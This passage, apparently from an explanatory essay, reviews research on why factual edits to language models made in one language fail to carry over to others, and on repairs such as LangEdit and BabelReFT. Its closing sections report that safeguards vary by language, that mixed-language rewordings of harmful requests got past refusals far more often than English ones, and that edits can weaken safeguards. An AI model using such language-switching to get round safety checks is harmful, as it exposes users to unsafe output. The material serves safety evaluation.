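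Many of the examples, such as the difference between "their" and "there" and the choice between "tu" and "vous" in French, have no clear connection to editing facts. Others resemble the study's prompts more closely. The French prompt "Mexx, ça a commencé en", about a fashion company, could end with a year or a place, so a model might give a sensible answer that does not match the edit. But the study's English translation, "that was started in", is just as ambiguous, so an edit could fail in English for the same reason.

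## Why edits stay in one language, and what follows for changing a model safely

Faulty machine translation could explain some of the failures in "Breaking Boundaries". Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) tried to rule this out in *CLM-Bench* by starting with facts written in Chinese. They had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, draft facts in 24 subject areas, such as Chinese literature and modern Chinese history, along with English versions. Bilingual reviewers then discarded wrong answers and poor translations, leaving 1,010 facts. One edit changes the main economic form of medieval Europe from the manorial economy to industrial manufacturing.

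Hu and colleagues used MEMIT to make a batch of 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. When they edited the facts only in Chinese, the model scored 63% on Chinese prompts and 20% on English ones. When they edited every fact in both languages, it scored 63% on Chinese prompts and 73% on English ones. Careful translation did not make the edits carry over to the other language, but a second set of edits in that language worked.

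| Language of the edits | MEMIT, Chinese prompts | MEMIT, English prompts | PMET, Chinese prompts | PMET, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% | 41.8% | 19.5% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% | 43.2% | 19.6% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% | 43.2% | 19.9% |

The PMET columns suggest that even 20% overstates the transfer. PMET's scores barely depend on the language of the edits, as if the edits had done nothing, and they almost match MEMIT's cross-language scores. The unedited model might therefore score about 20% in English and 43% in Chinese. An unedited model can score above zero because Hu and colleagues compare answers token by token, which gives credit for partly correct answers. They report no scores from before editing, but if this reading is right, almost nothing transferred in either direction.

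Qwen2-7B behaved much like Llama-3-8B under MEMIT, but Mistral-7B did not. It scored 7% on Chinese prompts after Chinese edits, compared with 34% after English edits, so the Chinese edits probably damaged its Chinese.

Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes from editing in Chinese and in English. The two changes were nearly at right angles, with a cosine between 0.027 and 0.042. The change from editing in both languages was close to the sum of the two separate changes, with a cosine above 0.976, where 1 means the same direction. They measured this in layer 12, which they chose because Chinese and English differed most there, so other layers might show more overlap.

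A cosine near zero also doesn't show whether the two languages differ in their keys, their residuals, or both. For two ROME edits with C = I, it is the product of the cosine between the keys and the cosine between the residuals. If each were 0.2, the product would be 0.04.

### Two obstacles between languages

Verma and colleagues measured the two separately in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Let k₁ and r₁ be the key and residual of an English edit, and let k₂ be the key for the same subject in another language. From ROME's formula, the edit adds αr₁ to what the matrix returns for k₂, where

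α = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The number α is the share of the update that reaches the second language. In the earlier two-dimensional example, k₁ was (1, 0), r₁ was (−1, 1) and C was the identity matrix. Suppose the second language's key is (0.2, 0.98). Then α is 0.2, so the matrix's output for that key changes by a fifth of the full update, from (0.2, 0.98) to (0, 1.18).

In Llama-3.1-8B, with ROME editing layer 20, the average share was 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. On average, an English edit reached the German key at about a fifth of its strength and hardly reached the Hindi key.

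The second obstacle is that a different language may need a different update. Let r₂ be the residual that ROME would write if it made the edit in the second language. Verma and colleagues split r₂ into γr₁, which points along the English residual, and a remainder r₂⊥ at right angles to it. An English edit can supply only the first part. The distance between the update that the second language needs and the one that it receives, relative to the length of r₁, is

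gap² = (γ − α)² + (‖r₂⊥‖ / ‖r₁‖)²

Suppose r₂ in the example is (0.4, 1.4), which equals 0.5 × (−1, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 1). Without any edit, α is 0 and the gap is 1.03. The English edit, with its share of 0.2, reduces the gap to 0.95. A share of 1 would overshoot and bring the gap back to 1.03. The lowest possible gap is 0.90, at a share of 0.5, so most of the gap remains however well the keys overlap.

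The measured values resemble the example. The part at right angles was 0.913 times as long as r₁ for German and 0.901 times for Hindi. Editing a different layer did not remove it. When Verma and colleagues picked the best of seven layers for each of 82 facts in each language, the average was still between 0.77 and 0.80. They also could not predict r₂ well from r₁. Three statistical methods explained less than 4% of its variation at layer 20, so a correction that uses only the English residual is unlikely to work. A correction that also uses the keys or the prompts might do better.

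### How often English edits succeed on a looser test

The same paper reports much higher success rates than "Breaking Boundaries", partly because it uses a looser measure. Its best results on CounterFact came from AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that removes from each update the directions that the model's other keys use most. English edits to Llama-3.1-8B with AlphaEdit succeeded on 97% of prompts in English, 90% in German and 59% in Hindi.

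As in the ROME paper, an edit passes if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. A model that gives the new answer a probability of 2%, the old one 1% and some third answer 60% would pass, although it would probably output the third answer and fail an exact-match test. If the model had not learned the fact in Hindi, it might rate the new answer as more probable about half the time even without an edit, so a 59% success rate may be little better than chance.

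The difference between languages is clearer in the size of the shift. According to the average log-probabilities that Verma and colleagues publish, a typical AlphaEdit edit multiplied the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old answer's by about 2,600 in English, 100 in German and 1.3 in Hindi.

### How far the geometry explains the failures

The first obstacle explains the difference between German and Hindi better than the second. German's share was more than eight times Hindi's, while the part at right angles was about the same size in both. The update German needed was also more like the English one, with a γ of 0.470 against 0.231 for Hindi.

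Much of the mismatch appears even within English. In a comparison of 21 facts, the part at right angles was 0.718 for an English paraphrase, 0.826 for a German translation and 0.941 for a Hindi one. This fits the finding in "Breaking Boundaries" that rewording a prompt can hurt an edit about as much as translating the prompt into another European language.

The gap is also a poor guide to which edits fail. Verma and colleagues measured how much more an edit in the tested language raised the new answer's probability than an English edit did. The rank correlations between this difference and the gap were between 0.11 and 0.22, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One possible reason is that many vectors could make a model give the same answer. ROME's search finds one of them, so an update can point away from r₂ and still work.

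Verma and colleagues' attempt to fix the problem gives stronger evidence that the geometric explanation is incomplete. They trained layers 16 to 25 to represent the same subject similarly across languages, then repeated the ROME edits. The gaps in the table come from applying the formula above to their published averages.

| Language | Share of the update (α), before → after | Gap, before → after | Success rate, before → after |
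|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 72.6% → 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.92 → 1.02 | 49.6% → 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 33.6% → 39.5% |

Hindi's share rose about 25-fold, but its success rate hardly changed. By itself, that result could mean the second obstacle was still blocking the edits. The German and Urdu results are harder to explain, because German's gap shrank slightly while its success rate fell by 11 points, and Urdu's gap grew while its success rate rose by 12.

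Before the training, ROME's English edits succeeded on only 50.8% of English prompts, a lower rate than in German. The training raised the English rate to 63.6%, so some of the changes in other languages may reflect better or worse editing in general. The training also lowered accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, by 4 to 8 points in every language.

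*MLaKE*, a set of editing tests in five languages, attributes poor transfer to models using distinct parameters for different languages. The geometric results are compatible with this explanation but do not establish it, because languages may share a representation of a fact outside the layer that ROME edits.

### Two repairs and their costs

If an edit does not carry over to other languages, developers can make it separately in each one, but later edits may disturb earlier ones. In the two-dimensional example, an edit for the second-language key (0.2, 0.98) would also change the output for the English key (1, 0), because the two keys are not perpendicular.

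*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents LangEdit, a method that prevents this. Before each new batch of edits, LangEdit removes from the update any direction that the keys of earlier edits use. In the example, it would drop the first coordinate of the new key and write the update only along (0, 0.98). The second-language key can still receive its full update, and the English key receives none of it.

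After 2,400 edits to Llama-3-8B, 400 in each of English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese, the model gave the required answer 82.5% of the time with LangEdit, 80.3% with AlphaEdit and 1.5% with MEMIT, compared with 31.2% before editing. Most of the improvement over MEMIT therefore came with AlphaEdit, which already protects the model's older keys. LangEdit added about two points but used 21% more computing time than AlphaEdit (1,549 seconds per 100 edits instead of 1,277) and about 10% more memory. Someone must also supply every edit in every language.

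Sun and colleagues also tested European languages left out of the edits. The edited model scored 56% to 59% in these languages, compared with 30% to 32% before editing. This gain is about half of what editing a language directly produces, which is close to the rate of transfer among European languages in "Breaking Boundaries". Here the scores from before editing rule out that the model already knew the answers.

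The other repair, BabelReFT, comes from *BabelEdits* and does not change the model's weights. It stores a list of each subject's names in many languages, taken from a multilingual dictionary and machine translation. When one of those names appears in a prompt, the software applies a small learned adjustment to the model's internal states at that name. Because it finds the subject by matching text, it does not depend on overlap between keys.

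After 1,042 English edits to Llama 3.1 8B, BabelReFT scored 98.5 in English, 64.4 in Italian, 49.9 in French, 19.4 in Japanese and 2.2 in Burmese. The score is based on how far an edit raises the probability of the new answer. The edits did little damage to the model's general abilities. Its score on XQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, went from 29.6% to 29.2%. A version of ROME designed to limit such damage reduced the XQuAD score to zero after only 100 edits.

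The low scores in Japanese and Burmese are further evidence that recognising the subject is not enough. The same adjustment may not suit every language, which would be consistent with the second obstacle, although the model may also be bad at writing the answers in Burmese. Replacing the name lists with English names alone lowered the average score on the main test only modestly, from 36.5 to 32.1, probably because many names are spelled the same in several languages. On prompts that used an alias, the average fell much more, from 27.9 to 12.0.

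Storing 10,000 subjects takes only about 1.3 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Keeping complete lists of names in every language would take more work. And the edited model could still barely infer a further fact from a new one, scoring 1.3.

### From facts to safeguards

"Breaking Boundaries" edited facts such as the location of a lighthouse. It did not test whether a change to a model's safety behaviour, such as teaching it to refuse a dangerous request, carries over between languages. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, who also co-wrote "Breaking Boundaries", write in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) that safety fixes and factual corrections may work as "English-only upgrades" for users in the Global South.

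They cite the original study as their evidence on edits. They also say that merging models reduced the gaps between languages, but in that study the merged model did worse than the specialised ones in every same-language comparison.

On safety, Mukherjee's group cites separate work, including XThreatBench, a set of 3,150 harmful or borderline prompts in ten languages. Open models gave more unsafe responses in low-resource languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and training on English alone often missed these failures. Adjusting the parts of the model most responsible for harmful output in each language, about 3% of its parameters, improved safety in all ten. In another study they cite, harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% of the time when the researchers reworded them in a mixture of languages.

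These results support the claim that safeguards vary by language, but none shows what happens when someone uses ROME or MEMIT to change a safeguard in English. The measurements for factual edits may not apply to safeguards, because a factual edit depends on a key for one subject, whereas a refusal has to cover many subjects and phrasings. Verma and colleagues say they did not test safety edits, though they too call for testing in every language in which developers deploy a model.

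IndicSafe, a separate test of safety behaviour in 12 Indian languages, found only 12.8% agreement across them. If that figure counts only prompts on which all 12 languages agree, it can be low even when each language usually gives the same result. For example, if each language independently gave the usual result 84% of the time, all 12 would agree on only about 12% of prompts. Even so, testing a model with that record in one language would not show that it is safe in all 12. Related work that shares some authors with "Breaking Boundaries" also found that edits can weaken a model's safeguards.

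### Keeping a log and testing every language

"Breaking Boundaries" advises developers to keep a log of edits and to test each edit in every language they serve. A log takes little storage and makes edits easier to reverse. A ROME edit to Llama-3.1-8B can be stored as one column and one row, which total 18,432 numbers, or about 37 kilobytes at two bytes each. Engineers could later subtract the stored change, but this would not fully restore the model if they had made other edits in the meantime, because each later edit depends on the weights at the time it is made. The log should also include the test results for each language, because a record of the change alone does not show whether the edit worked in Tamil, for example.

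The evidence for testing in every language is stronger, and it covers side effects as well as the edited fact. *BabelEdits* describes single edits, made by fine-tuning one layer, that badly damaged a model in languages other than the one edited. One Japanese edit disabled the model in many languages. A German edit harmed English much less than other languages, so a developer who tested only in English could have missed the damage. These edits were among the most destructive in the experiment.

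The form of the test also affects how much damage it detects. After 500 edits by the same fine-tuning method, Llama 3.1's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 73.6% to 68.1%. On XQuAD, where it had to write the answer, its score fell from 29.6% to 1.6%. Developers should therefore ask the model to write answers before and after the edit. For a safety fix, the prompts should include harmful requests in each language and in mixtures of languages.

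"Breaking Boundaries" found that edits made in Tamil often failed even in Tamil. So if an English edit fails in Tamil and someone repeats it in Tamil, the second edit would need testing too.
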